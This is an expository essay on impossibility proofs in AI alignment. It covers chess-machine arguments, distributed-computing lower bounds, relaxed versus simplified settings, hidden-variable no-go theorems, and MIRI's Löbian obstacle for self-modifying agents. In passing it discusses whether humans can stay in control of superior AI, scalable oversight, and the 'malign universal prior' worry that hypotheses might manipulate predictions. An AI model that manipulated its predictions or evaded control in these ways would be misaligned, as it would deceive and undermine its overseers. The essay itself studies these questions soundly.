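# Impossibility arguments in AI alignment: what simplified settings can and cannot prove

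## What an impossibility argument is and why researchers simplify first

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the goals people intend. Researchers propose designs, training methods and ways of supervising a system. Loosely, a proposal is a safe solution if it reliably prevents the failures they worry about. An impossibility result is a proof that, in a stated setting, no solution in a stated class meets a stated requirement. The setting is nearly always a simplified one, a formal or imagined situation that leaves out much of the real problem so that researchers can reason exactly about the rest.

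An impossibility proof must state its setting, solution class and requirement, because it covers nothing beyond them, and words like "safe" are too loose to serve as a requirement. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such proofs, defines a system as safe if it stays inside a set of states that somebody desires. It defines alignment as a property of a group whose members each gain at least as much by working together as they would if some of them acted selfishly. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, instead treats alignment as systems following the goals people intended. A proof that no design achieves alignment in the group sense could therefore leave open whether a single system can do what its user wants.

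### Poe's argument about chess

The parts are easy to see in an old argument that went wrong. In 1836 Johann Maelzel was exhibiting the Automaton Chess-Player, a cabinet of machinery that seemed to play chess by itself. Edgar Allan Poe's essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, published in the Southern Literary Messenger that April, correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside. Much of the essay examines physical evidence, such as the cabinet's doors, the candles and where a man's legs might fit. But Poe also claimed that the matter was open to "a mathematical demonstration, a priori", because a pure machine could not do what a chess player does.

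The demonstration contrasts chess with arithmetic. In arithmetic, the data determine the first step and each step determines the next until the answer is reached, so wheels can carry out the calculation. In chess, no move determines the one after it. Onlookers would advise different moves, and the uncertainty grows as the game goes on. Even if the machine's own movements followed a fixed course, the opponent's free choices would interrupt them. The conclusion is that a mind must be choosing the moves. The setting is a game against an opponent who chooses freely, the solution class is every "pure machine", and the requirement is to play chess.

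Poe's point of comparison was Charles Babbage's calculating engine, which, according to History of Information, could compute only short mathematical tables. His argument is sound enough for machines of that sort, because an engine whose steps all follow from its starting data cannot reply to a move it has not yet received. But he applied his conclusion to all machines.

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described a machine outside the narrow class. It assumed a computer that can compare two stored numbers and use the result to choose which part of the program to run next. Such a computer can treat the opponent's move as more data. A strategy is then any process for choosing a move in any position, and Shannon's first example is to number the legal moves and always play the first on the list. This strategy plays terribly, but it is enough to refute an argument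 that no machine could play at all. A device that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 had already refuted that argument. It played king and rook against king and forced checkmate however its human opponent moved.

Shannon also showed that a machine could play perfectly in principle. It would list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of each line of play. Every line ends eventually because the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine would then mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss and work backwards, assuming that the player to move always takes the best available result. With about 30 legal moves a turn, one move and its reply give roughly 10³ possibilities, so a 40-move game gives 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move (the true figure is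 nearer 10¹⁰⁶). He therefore lowered the requirement to "a tolerably good game" and had the machine look a few moves ahead and roughly score the resulting positions by material, pawn structure and mobility.

Poe confused these two requirements. Shannon reports that Poe thought a machine that always wins would be as easy to build as one that wins occasionally, and so inferred from the Automaton's defeats that a person was inside. Shannon calls this a non sequitur.

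The same paper contains an impossibility proof about chess. If the rules are changed so that players may pass, no strategy for Black can force a win from the opening position. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position White just faced, so Black has no winning move either. The setting is chess with passing, the solution class is every strategy Black could follow, and the requirement is to win however White plays. The proof does not require checking individual strategies, so it covers even those nobody has thought of yet. It does not apply to ordinary chess, where White cannot pass.

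### Why researchers simplify

Researchers start with a simplified problem partly because nobody can prove or refute a vague claim. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) gives an example from the study of computer processes that have to coordinate. Edsger Dijkstra and others had published a series of algorithms for letting processes take turns with a single resource. The algorithms were hard to compare because each came with slightly different, loosely specified guarantees. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard then asked how many values a single shared variable must be able to take for two processes communicating through it to both get a fair turn. The best method they could find used three. To prove that two were too few, they had to write down exactly what counted as correct behaviour and which implementations they allowed. Lynch calls this hard work, especially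 defining correct behaviour.

The proof depends on what a process can detect. If the shared variable can hold only two values, there must be two situations in which the first process is in the same internal state and the variable holds the same value, but the second process is using the resource in one and idle in the other. The first process must wait if the resource is in use and go ahead if the second process is idle. It can't distinguish the two situations, so it does the same thing in both, which is wrong in one of them.

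Researchers also simplify because it is faster. Trained AI systems are slow to study, and their behaviour depends on details of training that theory cannot yet predict. Well before anyone can say how a proposed method behaves in general, a theorist can often describe a situation in which it would fail, and some alignment researchers work mainly by searching for such situations. AISI's open problems include finding the simplest toy settings in which failure on unfamiliar inputs is the most probable outcome of training.

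The third reason is that removing practical limits shows which difficulties remain. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in a 2015 essay that it chose its problems by asking what it could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. Its example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. A brute-force method exists for maximising a score. It treats every program up to some size as a hypothesis about where the scores come from, discards those that contradict the observations, and acts on the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to simpler ones. This method uses only the hypotheses' predictions, not their internal structure. To maximise diamond, however, the program would have to identify carbon atoms within its own model of the world, and keep identifying them after the model had changed to one made of protons and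 electrons. MIRI knew of no way to write such a program, however slow, so more computing power would not have solved the problem.

Researchers of this school work in an easier setting, meaning a simplified one that is at least as favourable to the designer as reality on every point. If no solution exists there, none exists in the harder real case. But MIRI had no proof that the diamond program was impossible. It had only failed to find such a program, which is weaker evidence, and Poe's failure to imagine a chess program shows how weak it can be. MIRI itself uses Poe and Shannon to make the opposite, constructive point. Exhaustive search was useless in practice, and Deep Blue, the practical program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later, but a person without the idea of a search tree could hardly have begun.

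Simplifying can also leave out something important, as an example in the same essay shows. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit whose tracks acted as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio would never have revealed this solution. MIRI uses the example to warn against relying on tests, but the warning applies equally to models on paper.

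### Terms that recur in the proofs

The worst case is the least favourable situation a setting allows, however rare. A chess strategy that secures a draw against every possible reply has a worst-case guarantee. The typical case is what happens in most situations under a stated distribution. Chess maxims, such as "the more mobile side has the better game", describe the typical case, and Shannon expected that particular positions could contradict almost any of them. Such a position is a counterexample, a single situation in which a proposed design fails its requirement.

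The choice between worst-case and average-case analysis matters in safety work. AISI warns that arguments from average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force a system into rare but unsafe states. One strand of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) deals with the typical case, judging methods for estimating a neural network's output by their average error over random networks. Because a worst-case impossibility proof needs only one counterexample per design, it is usually easier to produce, but it may have little bearing on what ordinarily happens.

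A reduction translates one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. Researchers can use reductions to prove impossibility because if the first problem has no solution, the second has none either.

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input in finite time. The standard example, from Alan Turing, is whether a given program will ever stop. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program, and many individual programs are easy to settle. A lower bound is a proof that any method needs at least some amount of a resource. For example, Cremers and Hibbard proved that fair turn-taking needs at least three values. A lower bound rules out every method that uses less, and Lynch counts lower bounds as impossibility results.

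### Five mechanisms

Brcic and Yampolskiy group impossibility proofs relevant to AI by what produces the contradiction. They argue that most of these proofs come from a mismatch of size, such as using finite means for an infinite task.

| Mechanism | Where the mismatch lies | An example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A formal system cannot reach every truth about its subject | No program decides for all programs whether they stop |
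| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Behaviour alone does not separate an agent's preferences from its way of planning |
| Induction | Finite experience fits many hypotheses | Averaged over all problems with equal weight, every learning algorithm performs equally well |
| Trade-offs | Several demands cannot all reach their best value together | Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule has every desirable property |
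| Intractability | A solution exists but costs too much | Shallow neural networks approximate some deep ones only inefficiently |

This sorting is useful mainly because it suggests possible ways around each result. When causes are indistinguishable, more data of the same kind will not help, so the designer has to add an assumption. The result about learning algorithms no longer applies once the problems share some structure. When there is a trade-off, the designer has to decide which demand to give up. When a problem is intractable, designers usually do what Shannon did and accept an approximate answer that takes a feasible amount of computation.

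The categories overlap. Cremers and Hibbard's proof establishes a lower bound on a resource but works by indistinguishability, and Lynch thought that all the hundred or so proofs she had collected rested on each process having only local information. The entries in the survey also vary in strength. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several as unproven, including Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure of success stops being reliable once people aim at it) and the thesis that nobody can write morality down as a code. They offer proof sketches for the three results they add themselves.

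### Two uses of a negative answer

Some researchers use an impossibility result to narrow their search. In her 1989 paper, Lynch asks what good impossibility results are, and her most obvious answer is that they show people when to stop trying. She observes that most system developers keep trying anyway, which she attributes to flexible goals rather than obstinacy. If they cannot achieve something absolutely, they may settle for achieving it with high enough probability, and the proof has at least made them clarify what they claim. Michael Ben-Or's randomised method for getting unreliable computers to agree is one of several that came out of attempts to get around a limit proved for methods without randomness.

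AISI's agenda belongs to this tradition. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI considers methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems. It asks when these methods have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be. In one method, two AI systems argue over a claim. AISI suspects that an exponentially slow step in the existing proof for this method is unavoidable, and it invites researchers to prove this or find a counterexample, either of which a designer could use.

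Others use impossibility results to argue that no safe advanced AI can exist at all. Yampolskiy, for example, has argued that people cannot both benefit from a superior intelligence and remain safely in control of it. Such an argument has to prove much more than a result meant to narrow a search, which need only cover the designs that somebody was going to try. Its solution class has to contain everything that anyone could build, and its requirement has to be one that people cannot safely relax.

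In their joint survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of safety but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable, though nobody has settled how high a probability is enough. They also find some of the theorems too specific, or too dependent on unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

People can feel sure that something is impossible and be wrong, as Lynch's experience shows. She and her colleagues believed that *n* processes could not share a resource fairly through one variable unless the variable could take about *n* values, enough for each process to record its presence separately. When they tried to prove this, every plausible proof failed, and the reasons for the failures suggested what features a working algorithm would need. They then built an algorithm with those features that used only about *n*/2 values.

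## When a result from a simplified setting applies to the real problem

Anyone who applies an impossibility proof to real systems has to compare the proof's setting with them, and what they need to check depends on the form of the result.

Let S be the solution class, W the set of situations that can arise in the setting, and C the requirement. An impossibility result then has this form:

For every solution s in S, there is a situation w in W in which s fails C.

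It carries over to the real problem if three conditions hold:

- Solutions: every design that people could really use lies in S.
- Situations: every situation in W can really occur.
- Requirement: the real requirement is at least as strict as C, so a design that fails C in any situation that can occur also fails the real requirement.

The derivation takes three lines:

1. Take any design that people could really use. It lies in S, so it fails C in some situation w in W.
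2. That situation can really occur.
3. A design that fails C in a situation that can occur fails the real requirement, so this design fails it.

If the conditions of an impossibility proof for a simplified setting also hold in the real problem, the proof's reasoning applies to every real design, so none of them solves the problem. If one of the conditions is false, the real problem may still be impossible to solve, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

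### How the conditions fail

Poe's argument about chess broke the solutions condition, because his "pure machine" left out computers that can respond to a move. A proof about AI designs can break it in the same way. Suppose a proof covers agents that maximise a single reward number, calculated as benefit minus k times harm. For any value of k, there could be a situation in which one unit of harm brings a benefit greater than k, and the agent will then do the harm. So no agent of this kind is harmless in every situation. Designers could instead have an agent discard all harmful actions and then pick the most beneficial of the rest. The proof does not cover that agent, though the agent may have other faults, such as doing nothing whenever every useful action carries a slight harm.

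The situations condition fails when a proof relies on cases that never come up. Turing's theorem about halting covers all possible programs, whereas programmers mostly care about the ones they write. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) points out that it is often easy to see that a real program halts, for example when its only loops run a fixed number of times. Byron Cook of Microsoft worked on TERMINATOR, a tool that had good success in finding programs that could hang. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* argues more generally that the real universe is a special case, much more orderly than the range of universes that such theorems cover. People can choose programs that do halt, or consider only computations that finish within a quadrillion steps. But if the programs come from an attacker, or from an AI system that writes its own software, the designer cannot count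 on them being easy to check.

The requirement condition often fails because a proof requires zero error where people would accept a little. Arbital's example of protein folding shows this, along with a failure of the situations condition. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is, roughly speaking, NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a practical amount of time. Natural folding doesn't solve every case either, because some proteins settle into a shape that is not the lowest in energy, and organisms use proteins that fold reliably.

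Other general theorems do apply to the real world. Arbital cites the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. Arbital also suggests a quick test for claims that some theorem makes machine intelligence impossible. Human brains are intelligent physical systems, so an argument that would also rule them out must be wrong. The test is less useful for claims about the safety of superintelligence, because we have no known example of a safe superintelligence.

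### A button that usually helps

A small example illustrates all three conditions. An agent can press a button or wait. Pressing helps someone in situation A, which comes up 99% of the time, and harms someone in situation B, which comes up the other 1%. The agent cannot tell the two situations apart, but it must always help in A and never do harm in B.

No policy succeeds in both situations, because a policy can depend only on what the agent observes, and the agent observes the same thing in both. It therefore presses with the same probability p in A and B. Always helping in A requires p = 1, and never harming in B requires p = 0. With any value in between, the agent sometimes fails to help in A and sometimes causes harm in B. In the notation above, S contains every value of p from 0 to 1, and W contains A and B.

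More computing power does not help. It lets the agent analyse its observation further, but nothing in the observation distinguishes A from B, so the analysis must give the same result in both. Even if the agent knows that the odds are exactly 99 to 1, it still can't tell which situation it is in.

A designer can get around this result by changing any of its three parts.

The agent could ask a person and press only if the person says that the situation is A. S did not include this policy, which meets the requirement as long as the person can tell the situations apart and the delay does no harm. A sensor that detected the difference would work equally well. But if the person sees only what the agent sees, the original proof applies to the two of them together.

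The designer could also rule out situation B, perhaps with a safety lock that disconnects the button whenever pressing it would hurt someone. An agent that always presses would then succeed, provided the lock works in reality. If the designer instead leaves B out of the model because it is rare, the system still does harm 1% of the time.

Finally, the designer could require only 95% success, counting a press in A or a wait in B as a success. The overall success rate is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), or 0.01 + 0.98p, so any p above about 0.96 is enough. Always pressing gives the highest possible rate, 99%, so requiring 99.5% would be as impossible to meet as the original requirement.

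Whether 99% is good enough depends on how much harm a press in B does and how many presses there are. If a press in A does one unit of good and a press in B does L units of harm, always pressing does more good than harm on average only if L is less than 99. Over 100 independent presses, the chance of harming someone at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A weaker requirement makes the problem solvable, but people still have to decide whether that requirement is acceptable.

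### Why a relaxed problem cannot be harder

Relaxing a problem means removing constraints from it and leaving everything else unchanged. *Relaxation-Based Search* gives an everyday example. Someone visiting their parents for the holidays books a flight without thinking about how to reach the airport, because they expect that part to be easy. The simplified problem can also show that the full problem has no solution. If no flight arrives before Christmas, no plan that includes both the flight and the trip to the airport will get them there in time.

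All three conditions hold automatically in a relaxed setting. Removing the limit on computing power adds designs to S and removes none, so S still contains every real design. Dropping some of the dangerous situations leaves only situations that can really occur. Lowering the requirement ensures that the real one is at least as strict. This is why alignment researchers want easier settings. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi uses the same inference to argue that if overseeing an AI system is difficult in a best-case model, it is difficult in reality.

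johnswentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, uses relaxation to decide which parts of alignment deserve attention first. Someone who drives a petrol car from New York to Los Angeles can plan the route without worrying about petrol stations, because there are plenty. With an electric car, the location of charging stations would shape the whole plan. Computing power and data are becoming more abundant, so johnswentworth treats them as petrol stations. Given unlimited amounts of both, researchers basically know how to make the best possible predictions. They could use a complete low-level model of physics, or Solomonoff induction, the idealised form of the brute-force prediction method in MIRI's diamond example. Nobody expects to build such a system. The idea is that any problem still present with perfect prediction is likely to be one of the hard ones.

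In the comments, John Maxwell pointed out that some failures do not occur with existing algorithms, and that researchers expect them only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. His example was the "malign universal prior", the worry that some of the programs that Solomonoff induction treats as hypotheses would contain agents who manipulate its predictions for their own ends. Since nobody plans to run Solomonoff induction, it is unclear how much this matters. Maxwell suspected that the key issue was whether scaling up any algorithm would produce such a failure, or whether it was a quirk of the one under discussion.

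johnswentworth agreed that trouble with one unlimited algorithm does not make a problem hard. Relaxing the problem allows designers to use Solomonoff induction but doesn't force them to. If they can avoid a failure by using something else, the problem is easy in the relaxed setting too. And any solution to the original problem is also a solution to the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem can never be harder. If it seems harder, somebody has made a mistake.

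This reply is correct, and it also limits what a researcher can conclude from studying a single idealised design. If that design fails, the result is an impossibility result that covers only that design. To get a result about the problem, the researcher has to show that every design fails, including those that ignore the extra computing power. Researchers often have no such proof, as with MIRI's diamond program, so johnswentworth calls a problem of this kind only a good *candidate* for a hard one.

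Researchers who simplify a problem for mathematical convenience may also make it harder without noticing, and so mistake a simplified setting for a relaxed one. The button example gives the agent unlimited computing power but removes the option of asking a person, which real designers have. The real problem can therefore be easier than the simplified one, in which case the argument from relaxation fails.

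A solution to the relaxed problem may not solve the real one. A method that needs unlimited computing power does not, for example, though it can be a starting point, as exhaustive search was for chess. Donald Hobson, another commenter on johnswentworth's essay, argued that good efficient algorithms tend towards some neat ideal as their resources grow, and that the ideal is often easier to find. Brute-force search, for instance, is simpler than the method programmers use to train neural networks.

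### The order of "every" and "some"

An impossibility result shows that every solution fails in some situation, but that situation can differ between solutions, so there may be no single situation in which they all fail. In the button example, each situation is easy by itself, because always pressing handles A and always waiting handles B. Likewise, every halting checker fails on some program, but there is no program on which they all fail. Any given program either halts or runs forever, so either the checker that always answers "halts" or the one that always answers "runs forever" is right about it.

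People also confuse two claims about AI systems:

- No method works for every system. For every method, there is some system on which it fails.
- No system is safe. For every system, there is some situation in which it does unacceptable harm.

AI systems are the situations a method must handle in a claim about methods, but they are the possible solutions in a claim about safety. A proof that no method works for every system therefore does not rule out the existence of many safe systems. People may even be able to prove that some of them are safe, just as they can see that many programs halt.

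A forum post called *The idea of an “aligned superintelligence” seems misguided* casts doubt on whether anyone can align a superintelligence, and compares the question to the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Proving this for every starting number is notoriously difficult, but anyone can check that 7 reaches 1 in 16 steps. Similarly, there may be no procedure that could make every possible superintelligence safe, but developers need only one safe design, and they can build restrictions into it from the start.

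This doesn't establish that a safe design exists, that developers could recognise one, or that they could stop other people from building something else. Alignment may well be impossible because one of these conditions does not hold, but a theorem about universal methods does not show that.

### Hidden variables and other no-go theorems

Physicists have long argued about what one of their impossibility results, which they call no-go theorems, establishes. Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probability of each measurement result. A hidden-variables theory would add unobserved properties that determine each result, so the probabilities would reflect only our ignorance, as they do in the classical theory of gases. In 1932, John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to rule out all such theories.

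Von Neumann's proof assumes that the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages. This is true of the averages that quantum mechanics predicts, even for quantities that nobody can measure together. But von Neumann also applied the assumption to hypothetical hidden states, in which each quantity has one definite value. The average of a quantity in such a state is just that value, so the values themselves would have to add up.

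*Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993) uses a simple example to show that the measured values of two quantities can't always add up to the measured value of their sum. For certain particles, measuring the spin along either of two perpendicular directions always gives +1 or −1 in suitable units, so two such values add up to −2, 0 or 2. But the quantity that quantum mechanics treats as their sum is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between the two directions, and measuring it always gives +√2 or −√2. The averages do add up. If physicists prepare particles whose spin along one direction is always +1, the average along the other is 0. Measuring the sum then gives +√2 about 85% of the time and −√2 about 15% of the time, for an average of 1.

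Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, objected that nobody had any reason to demand additivity of each hidden state. Experimenters measure the sum of two spin components by turning the magnet to a third angle, not by adding two results. This is a different experiment, and they can perform only one of the three on a given occasion. The hidden states only have to produce the right averages when taken together. Bell supported this objection with a working model of a single spin, which has one hidden number spread evenly over a range. Each measurement has a cut-off within that range, and the result depends on which side of the cut-off the number falls. The averages match those of quantum mechanics exactly. Bell needed the model only as a counterexample and attached no physical meaning to the hidden number.

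In terms of the three conditions, von Neumann's requirement was stricter than the real one, because he demanded in every individual case something that only has to be true on average. The philosopher Grete Hermann had made the same objection in 1935, but according to Mermin she seems to have been entirely ignored. David Bohm produced a full hidden-variables theory in 1952, fourteen years before Bell's paper.

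Scholars still disagree about whether von Neumann made a mistake. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that he never claimed to exclude all hidden variables, only those that fit the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. On this reading, the proof is valid and other people exaggerated its scope. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that a theory can drop additivity for the hidden states and keep the rest of von Neumann's assumptions, without significantly changing ordinary quantum mechanics. They argue that he overlooked this when he concluded that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for hidden variables to exist. *Hidden Variables* (2024) defends his analysis again. The dispute is over whether additivity was an unjustified demand or part of how von Neumann defined the theories he was discussing. Neither reading supports the conclusion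 physicists drew from the proof, that hidden variables of any kind are impossible.

In the same paper, Bell derived an impossibility result of his own that needs additivity only for quantities that experimenters can measure together. He then found a hidden assumption in that result too, that the outcome of a measurement doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. His famous theorem makes this assumption only when the other measurements take place far away. So any hidden-variables theory that agrees with quantum mechanics must allow distant events to influence each other, as Bohm's theory does. Some physicists find this unacceptable and consider the matter closed, but Bell did not. "What is proved by impossibility proofs," he wrote in 1982, "is lack of imagination." Mermin thought that this undersold Bell's own theorems.

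Cases like this led the philosopher of physics Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, to ask what such results can establish in general. He describes a no-go theorem as a contradiction between a goal and a combination of physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them, the framework in which the physicist works, and sometimes well-established background physics. Physicists must give up at least one of these, but the contradiction doesn't show which. They usually drop the goal because it is the only part not yet established. Dardashti thinks this is often a mistake, since the mathematical structures in particular tend to have little independent support.

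His main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. Physicists had hoped to unify the symmetries of space and time with the "internal" symmetries that relate different kinds of particle. The theorem lists five conditions under which the two can be combined only trivially, with neither affecting the other, and it ended most work on the idea. A few years later, three groups with quite different aims combined them nontrivially without weakening any of the five conditions, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had also assumed, without listing it as a condition, that a Lie algebra describes the symmetries. The three groups used a more general type of algebra without realising what they were doing, and none of their original papers mentioned the theorem.

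This failure of the solutions condition is particularly awkward because nobody can check an assumption they haven't noticed. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", which show researchers which assumptions they could try changing. If the alternatives also fail, the case for impossibility becomes stronger. He also warns that a theorem that rules out one goal may not rule out a weaker one. For example, Bell's theorem rules out theories in which all influences are local, but it doesn't rule out simulating the quantum predictions on an ordinary computer.

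Assumptions can also stop being true. In the mailing-list discussion *Provable security and foundations of mathematics* (2019), Sam Sanders notes that some no-go theorems rested on assumptions that were correct until the physical theories changed.

Impossibility results in computing avoid some of these problems. Physicists have no complete list of the mathematical structures that might describe nature, so they may have missed one. But an AI system that runs on an ordinary computer is a program, so a theorem about all programs applies to it, whatever its design or training. If the system can also use sensors or consult people, however, the program is only part of the solution that the theorem would have to cover.

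## Unlimited computing power: agents that build their own successors

Alignment researchers can overlook an assumption in their own settings, just as physicists did. MIRI's work on AI systems that build their own successors ran into an obstacle that may have come partly from the setting MIRI chose.

MIRI would first look for an unbounded solution, meaning a program that could solve the problem on an impossibly large computer, as Shannon's exhaustive search could for chess. This tests whether researchers understand the problem well enough to write any program at all. For example, someone might say that an ideal chess program should evaluate the true goodness of each move, and not notice that they have no idea how to calculate it until they try to write that part of the program.

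In its account of the method, MIRI warns that researchers may simplify away whatever made the problem hard. Suppose they want to know how an AI system could safely build a successor, and assume it can simulate the successor exactly. This makes the problem easy only because the system never has to judge a mind it can't predict. MIRI recommends working out what the simplification removed and adding it to the requirements. An exact simulator has to be larger than the program it simulates, so in this case the added requirement is that the builder can approve a successor at least as capable as itself without knowing in advance what the successor will do.

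The account also warns against hiding the hard part of a problem in an undefined term. With unlimited computing power, researchers know how to write an agent that maximises a reward signal, as long as an impenetrable barrier separates the agent from its surroundings. Without the barrier, the agent could drop an anvil on its own head, and nobody has a solution, even with unlimited computing power. Adding a term for "the value of all effects on the agent's own hardware" to the agent's calculations doesn't produce a program unless someone explains how to calculate that term.

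### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled self-modification as an agent deciding whether to build a very similar agent with similar goals. They called such agents "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next.

In the simplest version, the agent has a goal G and a set of axioms T, which covers arithmetic and the workings of its environment. It takes an action only if it can prove from T that the action leads to G. Its proposed successor follows the same rule with the same axioms. Call the two agents the parent and the child, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent reasons as follows:

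1. Building the child is an action, so the parent must prove that it leads to G. To do that, it must show that whatever the child does will lead to G.
2. The parent can't predict the child's actions, so it has to argue from the child's rule. The child will take an action b only if T proves that b leads to G.
3. The parent therefore needs to prove, for every action b that the child might take, that if T proves "b leads to G", then b does lead to G. With φ standing for "b leads to G", this is □φ → φ.

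Step 3 is the claim that the parent's own axioms don't prove falsehoods. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when φ is a contradiction, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

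Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and that we add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

Now let b be a disastrous action. If the parent could complete step 3 for b, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that b leads to G. The same is true of every other action, so axioms strong enough to justify building the child would also justify doing anything else. If T proves only true statements, the parent can't complete step 3 and never builds the child. The child may be safe, and the parent already acts on every proof it finds from the same axioms, but the parent can't prove that all such proofs are correct.

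The parent can approve a child with weaker axioms. If T is level 0, level 1 adds the assumption that whatever T proves is true, level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1, and so on. A level 3 parent can approve a level 2 child because it assumes that the child's proofs are correct. The child can build a level 1 successor, which can build a level 0 successor, and the line ends there. Starting at a higher level only adds a fixed number of generations. Each agent also reasons from weaker axioms than its builder, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make later agents more capable.

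### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted that the difficulty arises from building the formal system in the most straightforward way, so other constructions might avoid it. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggested letting the child think but not act. The parent then only has to accept particular conclusions, not everything the child might conclude. If the child supplies a proof, for instance, the parent can check each line. For a self-modifying system, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the original agent, or the protected part of the code, stays in control and never gets a full successor. Weaver found the problem much harder if the child may act. He described existing constructions for that case as clever but "nonstandard", and his own solution also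 relies on a nonstandard form of reasoning.

Another option is to weaken the agent's logic. The usual derivation of Löb's theorem needs a logic that can express certain self-referential sentences, follows the normal rules for reasoning about knowledge, and includes the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is true and whose beliefs are consistent, but who don't always know whether they know something, so Löb's theorem no longer follows. However, an agent with less insight into its own knowledge may have less basis for judging a successor built like itself.

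A third approach replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that probabilistic agents could approve their successors. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the most developed theory of probabilistic self-trust. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. For example, the algorithm might assign a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being 7 long before it can calculate the digit.

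The algorithm treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits. Such a trader could keep profiting from any lasting pattern of errors it could detect in the prices, so the algorithm has to correct the pattern eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues call any system that meets this standard a logical inductor.

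A logical inductor learns to be nearly certain that its axioms lead to no contradiction provable below a given length, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. It can also handle sentences that refer to its own beliefs, such as "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents". Traders should buy this sentence if its price is below 80 cents, because it is then true, and sell if the price is higher, because it is then false. As the inductor learns the pattern, its price for such sentences settles so close to 80 cents that traders can't predict whether it will be above or below.

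The self-trust theorem says, very roughly, that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, then under that supposition it now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%, even if it otherwise considers φ unlikely. The equivalent property for proofs is □φ → φ for every φ. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that any sufficiently strong reasoner with that property is inconsistent.

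Even an agent that reasons with probabilities can't trust its later self with perfect precision. Consider the sentence "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the later self gives it exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so the present self should not adopt that estimate. The theorem avoids such cases by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractically slow, that its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and that it does not choose actions. It gives a reasoner grounds to trust its own later beliefs, but doesn't determine whether an agent should build a particular successor.

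### Trust without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines the actions of agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by probability. An agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses in advance a policy for every situation it might face. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, so self-modification can't be strictly better if only outward behaviour affects utility. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already made all its decisions never has to trust a later one. The simplification removes the hard part of the problem, which is the failure MIRI warned about.

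An agent that makes each decision when it comes up can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it chooses red too. It might then do better by modifying itself, so the theorem has to assume that such problems don't arise.

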